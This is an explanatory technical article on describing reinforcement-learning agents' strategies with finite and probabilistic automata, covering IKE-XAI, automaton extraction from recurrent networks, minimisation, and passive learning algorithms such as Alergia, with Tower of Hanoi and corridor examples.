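# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents' strategies with automata learned during training

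## What does it mean to describe an agent's strategy with an automaton?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent stores what it learns in a table of numbers or in the weights of a neural network, both of which are hard for people to read. To make the agent's strategy easier to read, researchers can record what it does and condense the recordings into a finite automaton, a diagram of a few states joined by labelled arrows. If they repeat this at several points in training, they can compare the diagrams to look for the moment when the strategy stops changing. In *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI*, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues (2022) developed such a method, IKE-XAI (Implicit Knowledge Extraction with eXplainable Artificial Intelligence), for an agent learning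 the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

### An agent learns the Tower of Hanoi

The usual small version of the Tower of Hanoi has three rods and three disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing it on a smaller one, to carry the whole stack from one rod to another. Each disk can be on any of the three rods, and the disks on a rod can lie in only one order, so the puzzle has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 situations. The smallest disk can always move to either of the other two rods, and one more move, between those two rods, is legal unless both are empty. There are therefore three legal moves in 24 situations and two in the other three, where the whole stack is on one rod. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* (Donnarumma, Maisto and Pezzulo, 2016) draws the puzzle as a map of 27 points and 39 connections. The shortest path on the map from a full stack on one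 rod to a full stack on another takes seven moves.

At each step a reinforcement-learning agent is in some situation *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a number *r* as its reward and arrives in a new situation *s′*. (Most papers call *s* a "state", which is easily confused with the states of an automaton.) An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, which here is the solved puzzle. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can pick one action or assign probabilities to several. A good policy produces a high return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

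Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to try some that look bad. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. The agent explores by picking a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the action that currently looks best.

Q-learning is one of the simplest algorithms of this family. It keeps a number Q(*s*, *a*) for every situation and action, an estimate of the return from taking *a* in *s* and acting well from then on. After each move it corrects the estimate:

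$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between what the move turned out to be worth (its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and what the agent had expected. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference the agent corrects in each update.

Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?*, ran Q-learning on the three-disk puzzle with α = 1, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05. A move that completed the puzzle earned 100, an illegal move minus infinity, and any other move 0. With α = 1, the old estimate drops out of the formula. Suppose the table starts at zero. When the agent first solves the puzzle by chance, the last move gets the value 100. The next time the agent plays the move before it, that move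 gets 80, and on some later visit the one before that gets 64. The values spread backwards until the first of the seven moves has the value 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26. Every detour multiplies the value by further factors of 0.8, so an agent that always picks the move with the highest value takes the shortest route.

In that experiment, an untrained agent needed on the order of a hundred moves to solve the puzzle. Its play began to differ from random play after about 10 episodes, the number of moves started to fall sharply after about 100, and the agent reached the seven-move optimum after about 1,000. These figures show how fast the agent improved, but not how it played at episode 50 or 500, such as whether it wandered or had settled into one habitual detour. The Q-values alone don't show this either. *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues,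 2024) restates the classical guarantee that, under mild assumptions, Q-learning converges as long as the agent keeps visiting every pair of situation and action. But the agent's choice depends only on which action has the largest Q-value, so its behaviour can stay the same while the Q-values are still changing.

### Moves as strings of symbols

The puzzle has six possible moves, one for each ordered pair of rods. *Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions* (2019) writes them as the letters *a* to *f*, so a game becomes a string. If the letters stand for the moves 1→2, 1→3, 2→1, 2→3, 3→1 and 3→2, in that order, the shortest transfer from rod 1 to rod 3 is *bafbcdb*. Such a record is called a trace. Traces may also include what the agent observed. Hasanbeig and colleagues use the term for the labels on the situations the agent passed through, without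 its actions.

Someone has to choose the automaton's symbols. This is easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where the moves are already few and distinct. An agent that steers by camera images first needs an abstraction, which maps its raw observations and actions to a small alphabet. The automaton cannot represent any difference that this mapping discards.

*Semantic RL with Action Grammars* (2019) goes beyond writing moves as letters by treating a policy as the generator of a language and traces as sentences sampled from that language. It uses this idea to speed up learning, turning strings that recur in good play into ready-made actions for the agent. The idea is also useful for describing a policy, because automata are the standard tool for describing languages of this kind.

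An agent's traces show only part of its policy. Donnarumma and colleagues count about 10¹² possible policies for the three-disk puzzle, and they point out that two policies produce the same path if they agree on every situation along it, however much they differ elsewhere. The seven-move solution fixes the agent's choice in seven situations. That leaves 18 situations with three legal moves and one with two (the goal itself needs no move), so 2 × 3¹⁸, or roughly 775 million, policies all yield the trace *bafbcdb* from the usual start. An automaton learned from such traces describes the strategy these policies share, meaning their regular behaviour from the starting situations considered.

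### Finite and probabilistic automata

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols, one start state, one or more accepting states, and transitions. Each transition is labeled with a symbol and leads from one state to another or back to the same one. The automaton reads a string symbol by symbol, following the matching transitions from the start state. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state, and rejects it if it finishes elsewhere or if a symbol has no matching transition.

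An agent can walk from the entrance of a building to an office by one of two corridors. After turning left (*l*), it needs two steps forward (*s*, *s*), and after turning right (*r*), it needs one. Four states are enough for an automaton to describe these routes. State 0 is the start, from which *l* leads to state 1 and *r* leads to state 2. From state 1, *s* leads to state 2, and from state 2, *s* leads to state 3, the accepting state. The automaton accepts only *lss* and *rs*.

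The agent can reach state 2 after *ls* or after *r*, which lead to two different places in the building. The automaton represents both with one state because in either case the walk ends after one more step. The states of a behavioural automaton summarise history, and a reader who takes them for locations, or for the 27 situations of a puzzle, will misread the diagram.

The automaton described so far shows what the agent can do, but not how often it does it. A probabilistic automaton adds a probability to each transition. In each state, the probabilities of the outgoing transitions and of stopping there sum to one. The simplest way to estimate a transition's probability is to divide the number of times the traces use it by the number of times they visit the state it leaves. *Modeling Implicit Learning* (Chraibi Kaadoud, 2022) uses the counts themselves as weights, adding one to a transition's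 weight each time a sequence passes along it. It also adds a start node, numbered −1, to mark where sequences begin.

Suppose a researcher records 100 walks early in the agent's training and 100 more near the end, with these invented counts:

| Transition | Symbol | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | *l* | 60 | 3 |
| 0 → 2 | *r* | 40 | 97 |
| 1 → 2 | *s* | 60 | 3 |
| 2 → 3 | *s* | 100 | 100 |

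The probability of turning right has risen from 0.40 to 0.97, so the agent has clearly changed its strategy. But the automaton without probabilities is the same at both checkpoints, because the agent still takes both routes. The three late walks to the left may be due entirely to exploration. An agent that chooses between the two corridors at random with probability ε = 0.05 will go left in about 2.5 walks out of 100, even when it firmly prefers the right. Whether two automata differ therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the probabilities and whether the researcher turned exploration off while recording.

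The traces also do not determine a unique automaton. A single state with a loop for every symbol accepts every possible trace, including those the agent never produced. Hasanbeig and colleagues mention this trivial solution as a danger of learning from recorded behaviour alone. At the other extreme, an automaton with a separate branch for every trace reproduces the record without summarising it. A useful automaton lies between these extremes, and its position depends on the construction method.

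### Local and global, readable by design and explained afterwards

The most familiar way to classify methods in explainable reinforcement learning is by scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the agent just moved the smallest disk to rod 3, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. Methods are also classified by when the explanation is produced. An intrinsic explanation comes with a policy designed for people to read, such as a short list of rules, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque policy after training. *TREX* (2026) still uses both distinctions.

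In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds "no consensus" on how to classify them. One earlier survey divides methods by whether they explain the features behind a decision, the learning process and the task, or long-term behaviour. Another builds on a causal framework and separates perception from action. Saulières classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and how they explain it. He counts 88 works that give the policy itself a readable form. In 54 of them the agent learns a readable policy directly, and in the other 34 a readable surrogate imitates an opaque policy. Decision trees are the most common surrogates, used in 17 works, while nine works use graphs.

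An automaton learned from an agent's traces is similar to those graphs but takes less information to build. One surrogate that Saulières describes, the abstracted policy graph of Topin and Veloso, groups similar situations into nodes and puts probabilities on the edges. Building it requires the policy, a value function and data on the agent's interactions. IKE-XAI is for researchers who have only the agent's moves. It is therefore model-agnostic, meaning it treats the agent as a black box, as well as post-hoc and global. The last two labels fit a little loosely. "Post-hoc" normally implies that training is over, but here each automaton describes an agent partway through it. And "global" can cover only the behavior in the traces, which, as the 775 million policies show, may be a small part of what the agent would do if it started elsewhere.

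Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent makes many connected decisions, so an explanation usually has to cover a group of actions rather than one. An automaton does this by construction, which is a good reason to want one. Whether it explains the agent's strategy depends partly on the definition used. Chraibi Kaadoud distinguishes interpretability, the capacity to take apart the inner mechanisms of a black box, from explainability, which means giving a particular audience details or reasons that make the system's functioning clear. An automaton built from an agent's moves does not show the agent's inner mechanisms, so it can only aim at explainability, and its success depends on the reader. Wells and Bednarz found few user studies among the 25 papers they reviewed.

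### Three different objects called "the automaton"

Reinforcement-learning papers use automata for several purposes and describe quite different objects in nearly the same words. The automaton discussed so far is a model of the agent's behaviour.

DeepSynth, a method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, learns an automaton that models the task. It is meant for tasks where reward is rare and depends on doing several things in an unknown order, as in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to collect a key, among other things. As the agent explores, DeepSynth records labels for what the agent reaches and searches for a compact automaton that fits the records. The agent then learns from both its own view of the situation and the automaton's current state, which indicates how far it has progressed. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that this cut the number of training iterations by two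 orders of magnitude compared with deep reinforcement learning alone.

The subgoal automata of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues are also models of the task. Their transitions are labeled with subgoals, written as logical formulas over events such as picking up coffee in a simulated office. One state means that the agent has completed the task, and another means that it has failed. Whenever the agent produces a trace that the current automaton misclassifies, the system learns a new automaton. Reward machines are closely related automata that serve as the reward function.

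These automata are also learned from an agent's traces, so they are easily confused with automata of behaviour. The difference is whether the automaton should change when the agent does. If the task requires getting coffee before going to the office, a correct task automaton is correct for both a clumsy agent and an expert one. An automaton of behaviour should change with the agent, which is why it is useful to learn one at several checkpoints. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, however. Saulières lists a 2021 paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues, apparently the first version of DeepSynth, among policies that are readable by design, and puts subgoal automata with hierarchical policies. That is defensible, because when an agent consults a task automaton at every step, the automaton is part of its decision rule.

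"Automaton" can also refer to a machine that researchers extract from the agent's own network. Some agents use a recurrent neural network, which stores what it has read so far in a vector called its hidden state. Koul and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), turn such a network into a Moore machine, a finite automaton in which every state has an output, here the agent's action. This method uses the agent's internals as well as its behavior, and it works only for agents with a recurrent network.

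IKE-XAI also extracts its automaton from a recurrent network, but that network is an auxiliary one trained on the agent's recorded moves. The method builds on a technique from *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019), which trains a network on sequences of symbols and then extracts the rules the network has learned. The agent itself is a Q-learner, and IKE-XAI does not examine its internals. The automaton therefore models the agent's behaviour as the auxiliary network has learned it.

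### From recordings to a comparison

The researcher picks several checkpoints in training and records traces of the agent's play at each one, always from the same starting situations. The researcher then learns one automaton from each set of traces, using the same alphabet and settings every time, because a change of method could otherwise be mistaken for a change of strategy. Finally, the researcher compares the number of states, the transitions and the transition weights in successive automata. IKE-XAI follows this procedure, with the auxiliary network as the middle step. A conference abstract of the same title reports such comparisons for puzzles of three, four and six disks. The automata changed markedly as the agent came to need fewer moves, then stabilised. The abstract identifies this pattern with the "Aha! moment", the psychologists' term for a sudden change in how a person sees a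 problem.

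## How can a recurrent network turn recorded moves into an automaton?

To predict the next move in a trace, a network has to keep track of whatever in the earlier moves affects what comes next. An automaton's states hold the same kind of information. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, which IKE-XAI builds on, therefore trains a recurrent network to predict sequences, records the network's hidden state after every symbol, and sorts the recorded vectors into groups. Each group becomes a state of the automaton.

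The approach is older than IKE-XAI. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trace the problem to a 1967 book by Marvin Minsky and the usual procedure to work from the 1990s. The procedure assumes that a well-trained network keeps its hidden states in separate regions, one for each state of some automaton, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the "clustering hypothesis". As *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out, a network running on a computer is technically already a finite-state machine, because its numbers have finite precision. But that machine has far too many states to read, and grouping them is a way to get a smaller one.

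### Training the network to predict

Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre use an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, in which gates control what each memory cell stores, forgets and passes on. At time step *t*, a cell updates its stored value *s* and produces an output *y*:

$$s(t) = f(t)\,s(t-1) + i(t)\,g(x(t)), \qquad y(t) = o(t)\,h(s(t))$$

Here *x* is the cell's weighted input, and *g* and *h* are functions that squash their inputs into a fixed range. The input gate *i*, the forget gate *f* and the output gate *o* each take values between 0 and 1. If *f* stays near 1 and *i* near 0, the cell holds its value for many steps, so the network can connect a symbol with one that came much earlier.

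The network is small, with 424 weights. It has seven input units, one for each symbol of the alphabet, and seven output units that estimate how likely each symbol is to come next. Four blocks of two cells each connect them, and the method records the eight cell outputs *y* as the hidden state. The network learns only from valid sequences, which suits the study of agents because a trace records what an agent did and gives no examples of what it would never do.

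Recording only the outputs was a response to an earlier failure. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) tried the same general procedure on several kinds of network. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre report that it failed on LSTMs, perhaps because part of the relevant information sits in the gates. They argue that a cell's output already reflects what its gates have done. This is only partly true, because when the output gate is near 0, the output is near 0 whatever the cell has stored. Two histories that lead to different stored values can therefore leave almost the same recorded vector. They propose looking at the gates and stored values in future work.

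### From hidden states to a graph

Next, *k*-means clustering divides the vectors into *k* groups so that the vectors in each group lie as close together as possible. The researcher sets *k* in advance.

The algorithm then goes through the vectors in the order the network produced them, beginning at the start node, −1. If a vector belongs to a cluster that has no node yet, the algorithm adds one. It draws an edge from the previous node to the vector's node and labels it with the symbol and the time step. If the edge already exists, the algorithm adds the new label to the old one. An edge's weight is the number of labels it has.

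Chraibi Kaadoud illustrates this with the symbols *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, whose hidden states fall into clusters 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0:

| Time step | Symbol | Cluster | Edge | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | 0 | −1 → 0 | a0 | 1 |
| 1 | *b* | 1 | 0 → 1 | b1 | 1 |
| 2 | *c* | 2 | 1 → 2 | c2 | 1 |
| 3 | *d* | 2 | 2 → 2 | d3 | 1 |
| 4 | *e* | 0 | 2 → 0 | e4 | 1 |

The symbols *c* and *d* leave the network in the same cluster, so *d* becomes a loop on node 2. The last symbol, *e*, leads back to node 0, which the graph already contains. The resulting automaton has four nodes and five edges, and it allows sequences other than the one it was built from, such as *abce*, which skips the loop, and *abcddde*, which repeats it three times. The only evidence that these sequences are possible is that the network's hidden states after *c* and *d* were close together.

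The algorithm keeps one edge for each ordered pair of nodes, so two different symbols that lead from node 2 to node 0 share an edge and a weight. Only the long label shows how often each symbol occurred. The algorithm also treats all the recorded sequences as one continuous list, so the start node has a single edge of weight 1, however many sequences there are, and other edges join the end of each sequence to the beginning of the next. Turning the weights into probabilities requires counting these joining edges as stops.

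### Too few clusters, or too many

If *k* is too small for the agent that walks to an office by one of two corridors (*lss* or *rs*), the clustering might merge state 1, with two steps to go, and state 2, with one step to go, into a single node M. The symbol *s* would then lead from M both back to M and to the office. This would make the automaton nondeterministic, because the current state and the symbol would no longer determine the next state.

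The network is deterministic, so its exact hidden state and the next symbol allow only one new hidden state. The ambiguity comes from the grouping. Wang and colleagues explain nondeterministic extractions this way and warn that such extractions can make a deterministic network look as if it had learned something random. A larger *k* makes the problem rarer but doesn't rule it out, because *k*-means groups vectors by distance, regardless of what follows them.

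One remedy is to keep only the most frequent transition for each state and symbol, as Wang and colleagues do. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses a similar majority vote in its clustering baseline. At the early checkpoint of the corridor example, the agent went from M to M 60 times and from M to the office 100 times. The majority rule keeps only the transition to the office. The automaton then accepts *ls* and *rs* but rejects *lss*, the route the agent took in 60 of its 100 walks.

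Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre instead convert the nondeterministic graph into a deterministic one. In the standard conversion, each new state stands for a set of old nodes. After the first *s*, the corridor automaton is in the state {M, office}, and every further *s* keeps it there. This automaton accepts both real routes but also *lsssss*, in which the agent walks straight past the office. Neither remedy recovers the distinction lost in clustering.

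Too many clusters do less harm than too few, because the next step, minimisation, can merge them. The method used here, table-filling, lists all pairs of states and marks every pair in which only one state is accepting. It then marks any pair from which some symbol leads to a marked pair, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states in each unmarked pair accept exactly the same continuations, so the method merges them. Suppose *k*-means makes separate nodes 2a and 2b for the hidden states after *r* and after *ls*. From both nodes, the only possible continuation is a single *s*, which leads to the office, so table-filling merges them back into one state.

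This repair needs enough data. Before minimising, the conversion sends every missing transition to a "trash node" from which no sequence can succeed. If the recording contains a symbol after one copy of a state but not after the other, the two copies look different and are not merged. In one Reber automaton from the 2019 version of the paper, minimisation merges nodes 9, 6 and 9_1. Node 9_1 is apparently a set of two clusters left over from the conversion.

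We can therefore learn little about the agent from the number of nodes in an unminimised graph, which is roughly *k* whether the agent wanders at random or follows one fixed route. Comparing node counts across checkpoints makes sense only after minimisation. But minimisation is based only on which sequences an automaton accepts, not on the weights, so the unminimised graph is needed to see how often the agent takes each route.

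Researchers often choose the number of clusters, *k*, with the silhouette coefficient. For each vector, the coefficient compares *a*, its average distance to the others in its own cluster, with *b*, its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. It equals (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*) and is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. Wang and colleagues used it on networks that had learned the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages made of 0s and 1s (one contains every string without three 0s in a row). The clusters were poorly separated when *k* was below 6, and raising *k* above 6 improved separation little.

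*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) ran 130 extractions for each network and grammar, with *k* from 3 to 15. The network's initial hidden state strongly affected the result when *k* was small but hardly affected it when *k* was large enough. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* set *k* to 20 and found that the exact value mattered little, since no Tomita language needs more than seven states. These results are reassuring for grammars whose correct automaton is known, but a researcher studying an agent's strategy has no correct automaton to check against and so can't be sure that *k* is large enough.

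### The Reber grammars

Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre tested their method on a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in 1967 to study how people pick up rules they cannot state. The Reber grammar has seven symbols, six nodes and 12 transitions, and it generates strings such as *BTXSE* and *BPVVE*. An embedded version puts a whole Reber string inside a frame whose second and second-to-last symbols must both be *T*, as in *BTBPVVETE*, or both be *P*. To predict the second-to-last symbol, the network has to retain the second one through the entire inner string.

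They trained one network per grammar, each on 200,000 valid sequences, which averaged about eight symbols for the plain version and 12 for the embedded one. Both networks then accepted valid sequences and rejected invalid ones more than 99% of the time. To extract the automata, they took 5,000 hidden states at a time, varied *k* from 6 to 500, and repeated the process ten times.

| Grammar | *k* | Average silhouette | Valid sequences accepted |
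|---|---|---|---|
| Reber | above 50 | above 0.80 | 70–100% |
| Reber | above 100 | above 0.875 | 85–100% |
| Embedded Reber | above 50 | above 0.75 | 85–100% |
| Embedded Reber | above 100 | above 0.825 | 87–100% |

The paper gives the worst-case fit as 80%, although its own range for the plain grammar starts at 70%. The silhouette score peaked near *k* = 400, where the computation took days or even weeks, compared with minutes at *k* = 50. Acceptance rates were lowest when *k* matched the number of nodes in the true grammar (6 for the plain version, 14 for the embedded one).

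That last result is strange because a small *k* should make the automaton too permissive. Every recorded sequence remains a path through the graph however coarsely *k*-means groups the hidden states, and coarser grouping generally allows more new sequences. If the automaton rejects valid sequences instead, the cause is probably a later step, either the conversion to a deterministic automaton or the test itself.

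The test starts at the node whose label contains −1 and follows the transition for each symbol in turn. It rejects the sequence if a transition is missing. At the end, it checks that the opening symbol *B* could come next, as it should after a complete sequence.

The automata received only valid sequences in this test because, as the paper explains in its account of the validation, the network had learned from positive examples alone. The 130,000 invalid sequences were used to test the network. The other sources are inconsistent on this point. One of Chraibi Kaadoud's slides and a figure caption in the paper include both valid and invalid sequences in the validation of the automaton, while another slide excludes negative examples.

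This gap is serious because a one-state automaton that accepts everything would score 100% on this test. The extracted automata are surely more selective than that, and the paper shows small ones that closely resemble parts of the true grammar, but the acceptance rates don't measure how selective they are. The researchers could have measured this, since they knew the grammar and already had invalid sequences.

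The automata that people can read are also different from the ones that the researchers scored. The paper's drawings show unminimised automata built from about 30 hidden states with *k* around 10, while the good acceptance rates come from minimised automata built from 5,000 hidden states with *k* above 50. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre acknowledge the trade-off and describe *k* as a cursor that the user sets according to how interpretable the result needs to be.

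### Electrical diagrams

The researchers applied their method to real data for Algo'Tech, which makes software for drawing electrical diagrams and financed the doctoral thesis behind the work. The company wanted to capture what its experts know but find hard to put into words. According to Chraibi Kaadoud, the researchers worked from three diagrams of 30, 31 and 86 pages. They used these to build an electrical grammar by hand, with 15 nodes and 25 edges, and the company's experts approved it. The sequences used 25 different components.

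The rest followed the same pattern, with 200,000 sequences for training, 20,000 for testing, and a network that was right more than 99% of the time. With *k* = 41, the extraction produced an automaton with 40 states. Experts who studied it found it meaningful and recognised in it many of their own rules about which components can follow which.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Experts had helped define the sequences, so it isn't surprising that experts recognised the rules in them. The published automaton also comes from only 93 time steps, or little more than two hidden states per cluster. With so few states per cluster, the graph is closer to a record of a few sequences than to a summary of a diagram. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre call the results preliminary and the evaluation subjective.

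### Reading the agent's own network instead

*Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* uses the agent's moves in place of the grammar's sequences. A Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table has no hidden states to record, so they come from the recurrent network instead. Because the network and the automaton are both approximations, their errors can compound.

An agent playing the Tower of Hanoi can see where the disks are, so it doesn't need to remember its earlier moves. The second network receives only the moves and has to work out the disks' positions from them, at least well enough to predict the next move. The automaton's states therefore reflect what an observer would need to remember, and some of their structure comes from the rules of the puzzle.

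If the agent itself uses a recurrent network, researchers can extract an automaton from it directly. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* does so with "quantized bottleneck networks". These are autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. In this paper, each unit of the compressed code can only be −1, 0 or +1. Koul and colleagues train one autoencoder on the agent's hidden states and another on its processed observations. They then insert both into the agent's network, so that everything the agent remembers or sees passes through a discrete code. If the agent then plays worse, they train it further to bring its action probabilities back towards those of the original.

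Each distinct code that occurs during play becomes a state of a Moore machine, so nobody has to choose the number of states beforehand, though the size of the code limits it. More importantly, the discrete network can still play, so its score shows whether the discretisation has lost anything that matters. A graph built outside the agent can't be checked this way.

With the larger of two code sizes, the method recovered the known minimal machine for six of the seven Tomita grammars. In the Atari game *Pong* it found about 380 states, which minimisation reduced to three or four without lowering the perfect score of 21. In *Breakout* the score fell from 773 to about 400. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and the discrete network never did. The autoencoder had reconstructed this rare situation badly. *k*-means might well have the same weakness,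 since a few unusual vectors have little influence on the final clusters.

Researchers who can run a recurrent agent may still prefer to work from its recorded behaviour. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records what such an agent observes and does, then builds a finite-state controller that matches the agent's recorded choices as closely as possible. One of its two methods does this by training a recurrent network with an encoded hidden state.

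### What minimisation hides

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), two of whom had taken part in this work, object to its last step, minimisation. Minimisation guarantees only that the small machine acts like the large one. It merges any states that can be interchanged without changing how the machine acts, even if they belong to quite different moments of a game. Danesh and colleagues show four frames of *Pong* that look unrelated to a human viewer but lead into the same state of the minimal machine. They couldn't say what such a state was for.

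To fix this, they start from the unminimised machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace a run of states without branches by a single arrow, combine parallel arrows between the same two states, and unroll loops that the agent goes through only once. None of this changes the agent's behaviour. The states that remain are the decision points, where the next step depends on what the agent observes. One machine for *Bowling* had 630 states but only five decision points.

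Differential attention identifies which parts of the image make the agent take one branch rather than another at a decision point. Functional pruning removes branches one at a time to test whether the score drops. In *Pong*, the simplified machine had a single decision point, which the agent reached once per round. The images on its different branches were nearly identical, and the choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. With all but one branch removed, the agent followed a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen and still scored 21.

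Koul and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from their minimal machine, which they read as a set of rules from the current image to an action, with no use of memory. Both descriptions can be accurate because this version of *Pong* is deterministic, so either the image or a count of the steps is enough to tell how far the game has got. Two automata can therefore reproduce the same play equally well and still lead people to explain it in opposite ways.

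Danesh and colleagues could prune the machines for all seven Atari games they studied to fixed sequences of actions without loss. Pruning removes choices that don't affect the score, even though the agent still makes them. Someone tracking how a strategy changes during training therefore needs the unpruned machine, since an agent may well stop making such a choice from one checkpoint to the next.

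The objection is weaker for automata built from moves alone, because there are no images for minimisation to mix up. Minimisation can still merge an early move with a late one, and only the long labels, which include time steps, show this. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre put those labels on the unminimised graph, and Danesh and colleagues also recommend that readers start with the unminimised graph.

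An unminimised graph is readable only if the agent keeps returning to the same states. In *Lunar Lander*, where starting conditions vary, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. In Atari games with added randomness, episodes shared few states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their discretisation may be the cause, or that the agents really store many fixed sequences and follow whichever best fits the current screen.

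## How can an automaton be learned directly from traces or by queries?

Each state of an automaton groups histories that lead to the same futures. A program can look for such histories directly in the traces, without training a network first. In passive learning, the program works from a fixed set of traces, so it needs only recordings of the agent. In active learning, it queries the system with sequences it chooses and observes the responses, which requires a copy of the agent that still runs.

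### Merging the nodes of a tree

Passive methods usually start from a prefix tree, which has one node for every beginning that occurs in the traces. Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *FlexFringe*, describe a software package that builds such trees and shrinks them into automata. At the early checkpoint of the corridor example, the agent took the route *lss* in 60 walks and *rs* in 40, which gives a tree of six nodes:

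| Node (moves so far) | Visits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | *l* 60 times, *r* 40 times |
| *l* | 60 | always *s* |
| *ls* | 60 | always *s* |
| *lss* | 60 | always stops |
| *r* | 40 | always *s* |
| *rs* | 40 | always stops |

To turn this tree into a summary, the algorithm merges nodes whose continuations look alike. If two merged nodes both have a transition with the same symbol, the algorithm must also merge the nodes those transitions lead to, to keep the automaton deterministic.

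Most implementations track progress with two colours. Red nodes are settled states of the final automaton, and blue nodes are their immediate successors. The algorithm compares a blue node with the red ones and merges it into a compatible one. If it finds none, it turns the blue node red, which makes that node's successors blue. It stops when no blue nodes are left.

The classic algorithm of this kind for deterministic automata is RPNI (regular positive and negative inference). It uses example strings that the automaton should accept and others it should reject, and it permits any merge that doesn't contradict them. An agent's traces contain no strings to reject, so RPNI could merge the whole tree into the trivial one-state automaton.

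*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes a version for machines that produce an output at every step. With the agent's observations as inputs and its actions as outputs, two nodes are incompatible when the same observation leads to different actions. This works for an agent that always acts the same way after the same history. An agent that is still exploring may act differently after the same history, and *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) shows that RPNI fails on such nondeterministic traces.

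### Comparing frequencies with Alergia

Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, learns a probabilistic automaton and needs no negative examples. It compares how often each symbol follows each node. Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, restate its test. Suppose the traces reach one node *n*₁ times and a particular symbol follows *f*₁ times, while the figures for the other node are *n*₂ and *f*₂. The nodes pass the test for that symbol if

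$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. If two nodes behave alike, the chance that a single comparison wrongly separates them is at most 2α, where the researcher chooses α between 0 and 1.

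The nodes must pass this test for every symbol and for how often traces end there, and so must their successors, all the way down the tree. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) sets out these recursive conditions for a later variant that doesn't compare how often traces end. This omission matters for an agent whose traces end when it reaches its goal, unless the researcher records the ending as a separate symbol.

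With α = 0.05, the square root is about 1.36. In the corridor example, *s* always follows both *l* and *r*, but the agent always takes another step after *ls* and always stops after *rs*. The frequencies differ by 1, well above the bound of 0.39 for nodes with 60 and 40 visits, so Alergia does not merge *l* and *r*. Nodes *ls* and *r* pass the test because one more step follows each of them and then the walk ends. Alergia merges them, along with the two nodes after them, and produces the four-state automaton drawn by hand in the first section. The counts give probabilities of 0.6 for the left turn and 0.4 for the right.

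### More recordings, more states

The bound shrinks as the number of visits grows. Suppose an agent moves the smallest disk with frequency 0.9 after one history and 0.7 after another. With 100 visits to each node, the bound is 1.36 × (0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.27. The difference of 0.2 is smaller, so Alergia merges the nodes. With 1,000 visits to each, the bound is about 0.09, so Alergia keeps them separate. The change from merging to separating occurs at about 185 visits to each node. Halving the difference quadruples the number of visits needed, so nodes with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.8 stay separate only after about 740 visits to each.

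An agent's automaton can therefore gain states when someone records more of the agent's behaviour, even if the behaviour itself hasn't changed. Researchers comparing checkpoints have to allow for this, and recording the same number of episodes at each one isn't enough. Bennetot and colleagues' untrained Tower of Hanoi agent would make more than ten times as many moves in a hundred games as the trained one, which could by itself make the early automaton larger.

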